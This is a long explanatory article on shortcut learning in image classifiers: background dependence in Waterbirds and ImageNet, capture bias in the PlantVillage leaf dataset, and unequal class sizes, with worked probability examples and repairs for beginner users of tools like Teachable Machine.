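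These figures are averages over random backgrounds. When the researchers searched for the most misleading background for each object, 87.5% of the objects had at least one that changed the model's answer to the background's class. The researchers also trained models on sets from a quarter of the basic size to four times that size. Larger sets improved overall accuracy but had little effect on how much the models depended on backgrounds.

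Those models are now old, and the more accurate ones already coped better with a changed background. But researchers are still working on the problem. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared repairs under conditions close to a beginner's: few images, a very strong shortcut, and the same shortcut in the validation set. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender found that having so few conflict images made the choice between models or settings unreliable. With three conflict images in the validation set, one lucky answer raises the accuracy on them by 33 percentage points.

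A network's design also affects how much it relies on shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added artificial clues to training images, using position and brightness to give away the class, then tested the models with and without the clues. Convolutional networks, the type that includes MobileNet, were less likely to rely entirely on the clues when the learning rate was low. Vision transformers, a newer type that splits an image into patches, made almost no use of the real features, especially when they had no information about each patch's position. Lowering the learning rate may not fix a beginner's shortcut, though, because artificial marks are simpler than a kitchen worktop and Teachable Machine trains only the last layers.

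### What newer models change

A good pretrained backbone helps because its features describe both the object and the background. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, argue that when a model fails on conflict images, the cause is often a final layer that gives too much weight to the background features. If so, better weights on the same features can fix much of the problem, which is good news for a beginner, whose tool trains little more than that layer.

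Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, followed the effect of a visual clue through the layers of a network, using Waterbirds as one of their two main tests. They found that the effect spreads beyond the part of the image where it started. After a certain layer, replacing the features at the clue's original location no longer undoes its effect on the answer. A correction at the end may therefore change the answer without removing the dependence on the clue.

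Some newer models need no training photos at all. These *zero-shot* models classify a picture from a written description of the classes, so the user's own photos can't teach them a shortcut. However, they may have learned one from the vast collections of images they trained on. Roder and Schweighofer tested three of them on Waterbirds:

| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on all test pictures |
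|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.5% | 60.0% |
| SAM 3 | 38.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 70.6% | 86.5% |

The second column is the share of correct answers, without the 2019 weighting. CLIP dates from 2021, and the other two from 2025. A ResNet-50 that Roder and Schweighofer trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way beat all three on both measures, scoring 74.9% and 93.6%. Qwen was told to ignore the background, and its accuracy dropped significantly without that instruction. Such an instruction only helps if the user already suspects the background.

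Backgrounds may not explain all of these errors. "Waterbird" is an unusual category, and a model can be wrong about which species belong to it. CLIP did much better on six versions of a task with four dog breeds in different landscapes. Its worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4%, while that of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 ranged from 34.5% to 89.1%. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that the models' training data included many dogs and that breeds have no strong link to particular landscapes, whereas waterbirds do live near water. A user who switches to a zero-shot model should therefore still test it on conflict images.

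### Finding the shortcut

Most repairs require the user to know what the shortcut is. A simple check is to photograph the background with no object in it. Because the classifier must choose one of its classes, a high percentage for a single photo of the bare worktop proves little. But if several photos of the bare worktop all come out as "mug" and several of the bare desk all come out as "key", the backgrounds are affecting the answer.

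The more direct test is to swap the objects, photograph the key on the worktop and the mug on the desk, and score these photos separately. Ten correct out of ten would be encouraging, but a model that gets a quarter of such photos wrong would still get all ten right about one time in eighteen. Thirty photos per combination give a much better estimate.

A third option is to photograph the object in front of a plain sheet. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) does this digitally as a control, pasting objects onto black, white or random-noise backgrounds to isolate what a model can get from the object alone. A failure on a plain background is harder to interpret, because plain backgrounds may be unfamiliar to the model too. Xiao and colleagues show a network that recognised an insect from the background alone but not from the insect on black.

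These tests won't catch every shortcut. Lighting or blur can also give the label away, and a collection may contain several shortcuts at once.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to collect more conflict images. In the toy model, if half of the images of each class are conflict images, the background's effects cancel and its weight after the first step is 0.5 × 3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. The bird weight is still 0.5, so the model starts by learning the bird. Adding only a few conflict images has much less effect. If they make up 20% of the images, the background weight after one step is 0.9, and the model still gives a conflict image a probability of about 90% for the wrong class. A beginner who owns the mug and the key can photograph each object in both places in a few minutes, but a biologist might need months to get a photo of a gull in a bamboo forest.

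If new conflict images are too expensive, training can give more weight to the ones already there. One way is to draw pictures from each group equally often, so each waterbird on land comes up about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Another is *group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, which keeps shifting weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues compared both with ordinary training, trying a range of settings for each:

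| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Aggregate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Equal draws from each group | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% |

The better methods lose 1.9 and 3.5 points of aggregate accuracy, so a user who looked only at that figure would reject both. They also require someone to label the background of every training picture. Giving the rare group extra weight helps less if the network can memorise that group. Without a stronger penalty on large network weights or stopping training early, group DRO reached only 76.9%.

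These results also depended on a validation set with plenty of conflict images. Sagawa and colleagues expected that choosing settings would be noisier without one. Delzer and Bender tested that harder case and found that the need for group labels was also an obstacle. They tried to produce the labels automatically by sorting maps showing which parts of each image had influenced the model, but this worked poorly for complex features and very small groups. The most consistently effective method in their comparison was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training set to break the link between the shortcut and the label.

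Retraining only the last layer, on a set with equal numbers from each group, takes little computing time, but someone still has to find and label the balanced set. Yazdan Parast and colleagues' method avoids group labels by focusing on the validation images with the highest loss in each class. Training takes a few minutes on a single graphics processor. The method still needs some conflict images in the validation set, or the images with the highest loss will be difficult for other reasons.

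Background swapping makes conflict images artificially. In Roder and Schweighofer's version, a person marks roughly where the bird is in 287 pictures, and a small network learns from these to find the bird in the rest. A program cuts out each bird, fills the hole in the background, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds for training. Roder and Schweighofer compared the repairs on Waterbirds, first with the 240 conflict images in the training set and then without them:

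| Training method | Worst group, with conflict images | Worst group, without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

The right-hand column matters most to a beginner who photographed each object in only one place. Giving more weight to conflict images cannot work if there are none, and in this column group DRO and last-layer retraining did worse than ordinary training. Heavier augmentation, which blended images and altered their colours, did not help either. Its worst-group accuracy was 74.3% with conflict images and 15.9% without them.

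Swapping has drawbacks. The pasted pictures can look unnatural, and the method only works if a program can separate the object from its background. The outline can be rough, but it should be too large rather than too small, because marking too little of the bird sharply lowered accuracy while marking too much did little harm. How the gap is filled matters less. Using the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points compared with a network built for the job.

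### When the background is fair evidence

People use backgrounds too. A grey shape on a lake is more likely to be a duck than a pigeon, and someone who ignored the lake would make more mistakes. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that context may be necessary if the object is blurry or distorted. Their models needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly. Training on random backgrounds made a model 17.3 percentage points more accurate on images with random backgrounds, but less accurate on the original photos.

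The objection is sound, and it rules out removing every background by default. But using context is different from letting it override a clear view of the object. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 95% of each are on the matching background. A land background then makes a landbird 19 times as likely as a waterbird. If the bird is clearly visible and its shape favours waterbird by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are 1,000 to 19, or about 98% for waterbird. If the bird is a blur that favours waterbird by only 2 to 1, the odds are 2 to 19, and "landbird" is the sensible answer. In the toy model the bird clue was always right, yet after one step the model gave 97% to the wrong class. Xiao and colleagues make a similar point about ImageNet, where people can recognise most of the objects without help from the background and the models appear to rely on backgrounds more than people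 do.

The 19-to-1 odds also have to hold wherever someone uses the classifier. They might hold for a camera that stays at the same lake. In that case, the aggregate score is a reasonable guide, and a repair could lower it. Even then, the rare cases may matter out of proportion to their number, for example if the camera is meant to find birds in unusual places. The mug and the key have no such link to their backgrounds to preserve, because the user chose where to photograph them.

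## Eight background pixels: what a plant disease dataset gives away

A plain background can still help a classifier guess the label, so photographing everything on a plain sheet is not a reliable fix for the problem in the waterbirds example. The photographers for PlantVillage, a public collection of leaf photographs, laid the leaves on plain grey or black sheets, yet a simple program can name the plant and its disease about half the time from eight pixels at the border of the picture.

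PlantVillage has 54,305 photos (some papers count 54,306), each showing a single leaf. Its 38 classes each combine a crop with a condition, such as "potato, late blight" or "apple, healthy", and together cover 14 crops and 26 diseases. According to *A Survey of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the photographers plucked the leaves and photographed them with one Sony digital camera in strong sunlight, cloud and shade. Many people practise on the collection because it is free, large and already labelled. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) cites a survey in which 67 of 160 studies used PlantVillage.

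### From 99% to 31%

Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained two kinds of network on PlantVillage in 60 configurations. Their best model, which started from a pretrained network, classified 99.35% of the held-out photos correctly. When they trained on 20% of the photos and tested on the other 80%, the best accuracy was still 98.21%, which suggests that the other photos add little variety.

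The photographers often took several pictures of one leaf from different angles. A random split would put some of those in the training set and others in the test set, so Mohanty and colleagues used a *grouped split*, which keeps all the photos of one leaf on the same side. They had records of which photos showed the same leaf for 41,112 images, about three quarters of the total. Later users often lack those records. *Attention-enhanced YOLOv8n-CLS for lightweight and efficient tomato leaf disease classification*, published in October 2026, had no consistent leaf identifiers and could not rule out near-duplicates across its split. Even with perfect grouping by leaf, two different leaves photographed on the same afternoon, in the same light and on the same sheet, can end up on opposite sides of the split.

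Mohanty and colleagues then collected photos from other sources, mainly through image searches, and checked them by eye. Their best models classified 31.40% of one set of 121 photos correctly and 31.69% of another set of 119, while guessing at random among 38 classes would get 2.6%. Each figure comes from the model that did best on that set, so both are slightly generous, and with so few photos, chance alone could move either one by about eight points. With the crop already known, as it would be to a farmer, accuracy on the first set rose to 47.8%, compared with 22.5% for guessing.

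The outside photos differed from PlantVillage in many ways, including the camera, the light, the surroundings and probably the stage of the disease. The drop therefore shows that the 99% does not carry over, but it does not show which differences caused it.

### A program that never sees the leaf

In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) looked at one possible reason. He reduced each photo to eight pixels, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. Each pixel is stored as three numbers, so he kept 24 of the 196,608 numbers in a photo.

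Noyan trained a *random forest* on these pixels, with no pretrained network and every setting left at its default. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on the class. Each tree sorts a picture through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the blue value of the top-left pixel is below 120. The forest classified 49.0% of the test photos correctly.

As a control, he ran the same procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits centred on a uniform background. The forest scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing evenly among ten digits, so the procedure doesn't produce high scores from borders that contain nothing useful.

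The 49.0% might well have been lower if Noyan had split the photos by leaf. The split was random, so the forest could sometimes match a test photo to another picture of the same leaf on the same patch of sheet. Some of the eight pixels may also show leaf rather than background, because a long corn leaf can run off the edge of the picture. But corn makes up only about 7% of the collection, so it can't explain most of the result.

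### How a plain sheet marks a class

A plain grey sheet looks the same to a person in every photo, because people adjust for the light without noticing, but a camera records the difference. The sheet's red, green and blue values might be 118, 124, 135 under cloud and 150, 143, 128 in late sun. These numbers are invented, but a decision tree could easily separate them with one test on the blue value and one on the red.

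The light becomes a shortcut if it varies with the label. A photographer who finds a field of blighted potatoes will probably pick dozens of leaves and photograph them all that afternoon, then photograph healthy soybeans the next week. Each session then contains mostly one class, so a program that recognises the session can usually name the class without recognising the disease. It doesn't need to identify the exact session either. If the border pixels narrow a photo down to two equally likely sessions with different classes, the program can pick one and be right half the time.

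Noyan calls this *capture bias* and separates it from background bias, where the surroundings really are associated with the object, as water is with waterbirds. Capture conditions include the camera, the lighting, the blur and the photographer's habits, and they affect the whole picture. He infers capture bias by elimination, since a grey sheet has no natural connection with any disease, and he had no list of photo sessions to check this against. Mohanty and colleagues found very strong colour casts in some subsets of the photos, which offers some support. Automatic exposure could also contribute, if the camera used it. A dark leaf would make the sheet around it come out lighter, leaving a faint trace of the leaf in the border.

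The same thing can happen with photos of the mug, the spoon and the key on a white tablecloth. If the user photographs the mug at noon, the spoon at four and the key under a lamp after dinner, the cloth will be a different colour for each class.

### Whether cutting out the leaf helps

The obvious fix is to remove the sheet from the images. When Mohanty and colleagues trained on leaves with the background removed, accuracy fell only from 99.35% to 99.24%. Noyan argues that removal doesn't solve the problem, because the light that falls on the sheet also falls on the leaf. His reasoning is sound, but his evidence for it is weak.

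Noyan chose blur as an example of a capture condition and trained a separate forest on that single measurement from the whole photos, the cut-out leaves and the backgrounds. The forests scored 11.7%, 10.0% and 10.8% respectively, compared with the 2.6% expected from guessing evenly. From this, he concluded that the cut-out leaves contain a similar amount of bias to the whole photos.

Guessing evenly among the classes is too easy to beat when the classes differ in size. The largest class in PlantVillage, oranges with citrus greening, has about 5,500 photos, so a program that always gave that answer would score about 10.1%. In MNIST, the largest class is the digit 1, and always guessing it would score about 11.3%.

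| What the forest saw | Accuracy | Guessing evenly | Always naming the largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight border pixels, PlantVillage | 49.0% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| Blur of the whole photo | 11.7% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| Blur of the leaf alone | 10.0% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| Blur of the background alone | 10.8% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| Eight border pixels, MNIST | 11.7% | 10.0% | 11.3% |

The eight-pixel result is still well above this baseline, at nearly five times the share of the largest class. The control looks even better than before, because 11.7% is almost exactly what always guessing the most common digit would give. The blur results, however, are no longer evidence of a useful shortcut. The leaf-only forest did no better than a program that always answers "orange".

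That doesn't mean that blur carries no information at all. A forest with default settings doesn't simply name the largest class. Given one meaningless number, it would hand out the classes roughly in proportion to their size, and its expected accuracy would be

(share of class 1)² + (share of class 2)² + … + (share of class 38)²

which is about 5% for PlantVillage. The blur forests scored about twice that, so blur probably does vary with the class. But it may vary for a good reason. A wrinkled or spotted leaf has more fine detail than a smooth one, and most measures of blur respond to fine detail. A cleaner test would take a single class photographed in two sessions and see whether a program can tell the sessions apart from the cut-out leaves.

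So Noyan's claim may be right, but the blur test doesn't establish it. Removing the background can also help even if the leaf keeps its colour cast. In *Advancing plant disease classification using an attention-based CNN*, from March 2026, a model trained on images with no background had the best average accuracy on corn photos from other collections, at 82.93%.

### Leaves alone and backgrounds alone

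Noyan's forest shows that the border contains information about the class, but not whether a network trained on whole photos uses that information. The ImageNet background experiments had to address the same question. In a November 2026 paper, Molhi and colleagues tried to measure a network's use of the background directly, using a smaller version of PlantVillage with 20,638 photos of tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 classes.

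They first trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact pretrained network, in the ordinary way. To make it depend less on the background, they then continued training on a mixture of one third original photos, one third cut-out leaves on black, and one third leaves on blurred random noise. Finally they tested the repaired model on 3,109 photos in three versions:

| Test images | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
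| Original photos | 98.97% | 0.990 |
| Leaf alone | 96.62% | 0.964 |
| Background alone | 23.58% | 0.259 |

Macro-F1 is the F1 score calculated for each class and then averaged, so that small classes count as much as large ones. Molhi and colleagues also combined two of the accuracies into a "background bias coefficient":

(98.97 − 23.58) ÷ 98.97 = 0.762

The coefficient doesn't show that about 76% of the model's predictive ability comes from the leaf, as they interpret it. A program that ignored the picture and always named the largest class would score the same on originals and backgrounds. Its coefficient would be 0, the value for complete dependence on the background, even though the program doesn't use the background at all.

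Guessing evenly among the classes would give 6.7% accuracy, but always naming the largest class, tomato yellow leaf curl virus (3,209 photos), would give 15.5%. The model's 23.58% is eight points above that fairer baseline. The macro-F1 is stronger evidence that the model did more than name the largest class, because that strategy would score only about 0.02.

However, the extra information may not come from the sheet. Blacking out a leaf leaves a hole in the shape of the leaf, as Molhi and colleagues acknowledge. If the outline revealed only the crop, a model that always named the largest class for that crop would be right about 28% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.11. The model must therefore have had some further clue, which could be the light on the sheet or the curled edge of a sick leaf. Brown, diseased patches could also have stayed in some of the "background" pictures,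 because the masking finds the leaf by its colour, and the researchers admit that it may work poorly on leaves that are not green or are badly discoloured.

The high score on leaves alone shows that the model can classify them without the sheet, but it may still use the sheet when one is there. A clue too weak to pick one class out of 15 can still tip a close decision between two similar diseases, such as early blight and target spot, which this model sometimes confused. Measuring that effect would mean putting each leaf on a sheet from another class's photos and counting how many answers change. The training images also included cut-out leaves but no backgrounds with a hole in them, which would raise the model's score on leaves alone relative to its score on backgrounds alone.

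For the model before the repair, the paper reports accuracy only on the original photos (99.13% in the text, 99.58% in a table). It does not give that model's scores on leaves alone or backgrounds alone, so there is no measured baseline for the claim that the repair reduced dependence on the background.

Other researchers have tested unrepaired networks, with mixed results. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four networks on whole photos and tested them on squares 20 pixels wide, taken from the corners and the centre. On 15 classes of PlantVillage, the networks' average accuracy was 87.5% on whole photos and 12.9% on the squares. The 12.9% is above the 6.7% expected from guessing evenly among the classes, but if the class sizes match those in Molhi's version, it is below the 15.5% from always naming the largest class.

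In the same study, a collection of weed photos shows that even guessing can be a misleading baseline. The networks classified 51.7% of the weed squares correctly, against 11.1% for even guessing, but accuracy fell to about chance when Dalal and colleagues tested on equal numbers from each class. They did not run this check on PlantVillage. The low PlantVillage score doesn't rule out that the networks rely on the background, because the researchers enlarged each tiny square to fill the whole input, which made it look very unlike a normal photo.

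Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026), in *TinyCNN*, used Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a model's answer. For models trained on PlantVillage, most of the heat lay off the leaf, even when the answer was correct. This suggests that the models did use the background. But the maps are coarse, so heat beside a leaf may partly reflect the leaf's edge.

### More photos or planned photos

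Mohanty and colleagues wrote that "more (and more variable) data alone will be sufficient" to raise their 31% substantially. Noyan disagrees. He argues that if photo conditions vary with the label, adding photos collected in the same way will not help, and adding them haphazardly can create new shortcuts. He gives the example of a later project that extended PlantVillage to 58 classes, 18 of them photographed only in the field and 28 only in the laboratory. A model that could tell field photos from laboratory photos could rule out many classes without using the symptoms.

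Recent tests mostly use PlantDoc, a collection of about 2,600 photos with cluttered backgrounds and uneven light. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) checked PlantDoc for near-copies of PlantVillage photos and found none, so it is a separate test. It is still imperfect, because the same study had to remove pictures filed under more than one class.

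Ho-Lam and Nguyen found that the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a relative of Teachable Machine's backbone, fell from 99.77% to 28.57% on 252 PlantDoc photos. The drop is about the same size as in Mohanty's test ten years earlier. Specialised methods can do better. *A Dual-Side Synergistic LoRA Framework for Full-Chain Fine-Tuning of Qwen2.5-VL*, from June 2026, puts recent results at about 68%.

Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, tested the "more data" argument on a large scale. They pooled six collections from the United States, India, Ghana, Uganda and Tanzania, for a total of 167,427 photos. These are the macro-F1 scores, as percentages, for an ordinary classifier:

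| Training photos | Score on PlantVillage | Score on PlantDoc |
|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | 98.9 | 11.5 |
| PlantDoc | 31.9 | 57.4 |
| All six collections | 96.6 | 37.9 |

The results support both sides. Pooling more than tripled the PlantVillage model's score on PlantDoc, and Nalwanga and colleagues conclude that data coverage and diversity now limit progress more than model design does. Variety also mattered more than volume. The model trained on PlantDoc's small, messy collection did nearly three times as well on PlantVillage as the PlantVillage model did on PlantDoc.

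But the pool included PlantDoc's own training photos and was about 65 times as large, yet the pooled model still did much worse on PlantDoc than a model trained on PlantDoc alone. This may be partly because it had to choose among 56 classes instead of 27. The pool also has the fault that Noyan describes. Cashews appear only in the Ghanaian collection, and one of the Indian collections contains only bananas. A model could learn to get the crop right by recognising the collection, using little detail from the leaf.

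Field photos don't guarantee a good model either. The March 2026 corn study trained a model on PlantDoc photos of two diseases and tested it on leaves against white backgrounds. The model recognised 100% of the northern leaf blight but only 6.25% of the grey leaf spot, so it gave the same answer almost every time.

The two positions are closer than they first appear, since Mohanty and colleagues asked for more varied photos, not just more of them. They disagree over the word "alone". The evidence so far favors Noyan, because variety helps reliably only when every class has it, as the chest X-rays from two hospitals also showed. However, none of these studies compares a planned collection with an unplanned one of the same size, so nobody has measured how much planning would add for leaf photos.

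### Mixing the conditions

Noyan's advice comes from *design of experiments*, the branch of statistics about how to collect data. The advice is to list, before taking any photos, the conditions that could affect them, and then either hold each condition constant or randomise it so that it doesn't vary with the label.

Taking every photo under one lamp with the curtains closed prevents the classifier from using the light to identify the class. But the classifier then learns only what a mug looks like under that lamp. This is fine for a camera fixed above a conveyor belt. If people will use the classifier in different rooms, varying the light and photographing every class under each light works better.

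Photographing every object in every place mostly keeps the background from revealing the class, but the order of the photos matters too. If you take ten photos of the mug, then ten of the spoon, then ten of the key, a cloud may pass or the sheet may get dirty along the way. Taking one photo of each in turn, and shuffling the order in each round, spreads these changes over all three classes. Similarly, a photographer in a field of blighted potatoes can pick healthy leaves from the same field and alternate between healthy and blighted leaves on the same sheet.

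A beginner can copy Noyan's test on photos already taken, without writing any code. They would crop a corner that shows no part of the object from each of the 300 photos, then train a new Teachable Machine project on the crops with the same three labels. With 100 photos per class, guessing at random or always naming the same class would score about 33%. On the 45 photos that the tool holds back, a score as high as 47% could easily be luck, but 70% or 80% would mean that the shooting conditions reveal the class. A low score is weaker evidence that they don't, because the backbone may miss a slight colour difference that a network trained on whole photos could still use, and the corners don't show how the object was lit.

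Noyan also recommends collecting a separate test set that matches the intended use and reporting accuracy on it, and considers this the most critical step. For a leaf classifier, the farmers who will use it would take the test photos with their own phones, of leaves still on the plant.

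## Unequal class sizes: six student teams and a controlled experiment

Taking one photo of each object in turn also keeps the classes the same size. Many beginners end up with unequal classes because they lose patience with the third object or decide that some objects need more photos. In *Co-ML*, Tseng, Davidson and colleagues (2023) watched teenagers make that decision.

Co-ML is a tablet app from Apple that lets several people build one image classifier together. The researchers tried it at a two-week summer camp in New York run by the non-profit Kode with Klossy. Eighteen students aged 15 to 18 took part in the study, in six teams of three. Each team chose its own project and worked on it for 9.5 hours over three days. These were the results:

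| Team | What the model had to tell apart | Training photos | Test photos | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | Five clothing brands | 399 | 231 | 51% |
| Plants | Six house plants | 657 | 174 | 93% |
| Donations | Technology, stationery, books | 985 | 203 | 89% |
| Foodwaste | Whole and sliced fruit and vegetables | 1,187 | 157 | 89% |
| Nutrition | Six foods and drinks | 1,521 | 302 | 82% |
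| Makeup | Five make-up brands | 1,609 | 253 | 86% |

Across all six teams, the correlation between the number of training photos and accuracy is about 0.5, but it is positive only because of Fashion, the team with the fewest photos and the lowest accuracy. Among the other five teams, the correlation is about −0.9, so teams with more photos tended to have lower accuracy.

Neither figure means much, because the tasks were so different. Donations had three classes that look nothing alike, and guessing would have scored 33%. Fashion had to separate five brands, often by a small logo, and guessing would have scored 20%. The students also added photos where their model was failing, so a hard task could lead to a large training set. Each team took its own test photos, mostly in the same classroom as the training photos. The teams checked their results on these test photos while retraining between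 17 and 75 times, so the photos served as a validation set.

### Equity over equality

Co-ML shows the number of photos next to each label because its designers hoped that students would keep the numbers roughly equal. Team Makeup started with 100 photos per label, but then added more only for the products that the model had trouble classifying. In Team Plants' final training set, 29.7% of the photos (about 195) showed a pothos, a leafy green house plant, and 8.7% (about 57) showed an orchid. The orchid was the only flower, and the model recognised it easily. Team Plants and Team Fashion both described their approach as "equity over equality".

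Tseng and colleagues conclude that students often prioritize *learnability* (how easily a model can learn a class) over class balance. This doesn't establish that the students were right, because no team trained a balanced version of its model for comparison.

One episode suggests that the approach can create new errors. Team Plants' model repeatedly classified the pothos as a succulent when the students photographed it from above. They suspected the soil, which was visible in both plants' photos, and added more pothos photos. The retrained model recognised the pothos but now classified the succulent as a pothos. The soil may explain both mistakes, but the pothos class had also grown, and enlarging a class makes a model more likely to assign uncertain photos to it, even if nothing else changes.

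### Why doubtful photos go to the larger class

Suppose a user has 270 photos of a mug and 30 of a key. Some of the photos are so dark and blurred that the model can't tell which object they show. These make up 10% of the mug photos and 40% of the key photos, so a key photo is four times as likely as a mug photo to look like this. But the training set has 27 of these photos for the mug and only 12 for the key.

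Because these 39 photos look the same to the model, it has to give them all the same percentages. If p is the share for the key, their total cross-entropy loss is

loss = −(12 × ln p + 27 × ln(1 − p))

A low p increases the loss on the 12 keys, and a high p increases the loss on the 27 mugs. The total loss is lowest where 12 ÷ p = 27 ÷ (1 − p), which gives p = 12 ÷ 39, or 31%. The model therefore predicts "mug" with 69% confidence, although a key is more likely than a mug to look like this. With 150 photos of each object, there would be 60 doubtful keys and 15 doubtful mugs, and the model would predict "key" with 80% confidence.

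The general formula is Bayes' rule:

share of class k = (prior of k × likelihood of the picture in k) ÷ (sum of the same product over all classes)

The *class prior* is the share of images that belong to a class before anyone looks at the picture, here 90% for the mug and 10% for the key. The *likelihood* is how common such a picture is within a class. The likelihoods favor the key by 4 to 1, and the prior odds for the key are 1 to 9. Multiplying them gives odds of 4 to 9 for the key, which is the same 31%.

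A clear photo outweighs the prior. If the photo favours the key by 1,000 to 1, the key still gets a probability of 99%. That may be why the orchid did well with so few photos. The pothos and the succulent looked more alike, at least from above, so their class sizes could have mattered more.

### How accuracy hides the problem

Suppose the test set has the same mix, with 90 mugs and 10 keys. A program that always answers "mug" is 90% accurate. Its recall is 100% for mugs and 0% for keys. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the classes' recalls, so here it is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. A model that gets 80% of each class right scores 80% on both measures, so a user who compares only accuracy will choose the program that always answers "mug" over this model.

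In the earlier example with a mug, a spoon and a key, accuracy is 89%, but balanced accuracy is (97 + 90 + 40) ÷ 3, or about 76%. The two measures are equal when every class has the same number of test photos.

The Co-ML accuracies are ordinary accuracies, not balanced ones. Only 5% of Team Makeup's test photos, about 13 of 253, showed the brand Neutrogena, so a model that got all of them wrong could still have scored 95%. Thirteen photos are also too few to measure recall well for that brand. A user who deliberately collects unequal numbers of training photos should still take equal numbers of test photos of each class. Even then, balanced accuracy can hide errors on a small group within a class, such as the rare waterbirds on land.

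### What a small class also lacks

A class with few photos usually has little variety too. Thirty photos of a key will probably show fewer angles, places and kinds of light than 270 photos of a mug. This problem is separate from the prior. If none of the photos shows the back of the key, changing how much each photo counts will not add that view.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* that low variety also makes shortcuts more likely. Their example is a speedboat class whose few photos all show the sea, so the model can learn the sea instead of the boat. To look for this effect, they trained one model on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes of equal size, and another on a version with unequal classes. They compared heat maps from the two models, much like those for the leaf classifiers. The maps were very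 similar for the large classes and much less similar for the small ones.

The comparison assumes that the model trained on equal classes relies on the right parts of each image. A different map could also mean that the model had learned the class poorly, so the result suggests shortcuts but doesn't measure them directly. The proposed fix trains the model to produce maps for small classes that resemble those for large classes, but a beginner's tool doesn't offer this kind of training.

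Adding photos to one class can also create a shortcut, as with the mug photographed in five places. In the Co-ML study, one member of Team Nutrition photographed oranges in her hand, while none of the photos for the other labels showed hands. The model then classified anything held in a hand as an orange.

### Four ways to correct the prior

With 270 mugs and 30 keys, a user could do any of the following:

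- *Oversampling* repeats each key photo nine times during training, so the classes count equally. The user must set the test photos aside first, or copies of them will leak into the training set.
- *Undersampling* keeps only 30 of the mug photos.
- *Class weights* leave the photos alone but multiply the penalty for each key photo by nine.
- *Prior correction* changes the answers after training. It divides each class's share by its prior and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

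For the doubtful photo, prior correction gives 31 ÷ 10 = 3.1 for the key and 69 ÷ 90 = 0.77 for the mug. Rescaling these to total 100% gives the key 80%, the same as with equal classes. A beginner can do this with a calculator, without retraining, as long as the screen doesn't round the smaller percentage to zero.

*Logit adjustment* builds a similar correction into training. It adds the logarithm of each class's prior to that class's score before calculating the loss, then leaves out the addition when the model is in use. During training, this gives the mug a head start of ln 9, or about 2.2 points, so the model doesn't have to learn to favor mugs. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) credits Menon and colleagues with showing in 2021 that one form of the method aims at the lowest possible balanced error, which is 100% minus balanced accuracy.

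None of the four methods adds a new view of the key, and undersampling also throws away 240 images of the mug. That loss matters little if the images are near-identical frames from one session, but it matters a lot if the user photographed the mug in 27 places.

### A controlled experiment on three collections

The summer camp results did not separate the effect of class size from other factors. Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2018) isolated this effect in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* by starting with classes of equal size and deleting images to make them unequal. They used MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's small photos of ten kinds of object, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The test sets kept classes of equal size.

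For MNIST, each large class had 5,000 images, between 10 and 5,000 times as many as each small class. The researchers varied the number of small classes from one to nine and repeated every combination 50 times, choosing the small classes at random. They trained 22,500 networks on MNIST, including those used to test the different repairs. Each network took longer to train on CIFAR-10, so they used ratios from 2 to 50 and trained 640 networks. They trained 15 on ImageNet.

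Class imbalance made the models worse, especially on harder tasks. CIFAR-10 models lost about as much performance as MNIST models did when the MNIST imbalance was roughly 100 times stronger. Oversampling worked best in almost every comparison on these two datasets, and undersampling was often worse than doing nothing.

The main measure was AUC, calculated for each class against all the others and averaged. Multiplying all of a class's outputs by the same number doesn't change how the pictures rank, so a simple bias toward common classes from the prior would not change AUC. The losses in AUC must come from something else, such as the missing images or poorer features.

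Buda and colleagues tried to separate the effect of having fewer training images from the effect of having unequal classes. They compared two training sets with the same total number of images and the same ratio between the largest and smallest class. Performance fell much more when half the classes were large and half were small than when the sizes changed gradually. Oversampling also improved the results without adding new images, so the imbalance had caused some of the harm. But it did not restore the performance of the full training set, which is consistent with the deleted images having contained useful variety.

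On ImageNet, no repair beat doing nothing. These are the AUC scores on a scale of 100, where the full balanced set scored 99.50:

| Small classes | No repair | Oversampling | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes with 100 images each | 99.41 | 99.35 | 96.85 |
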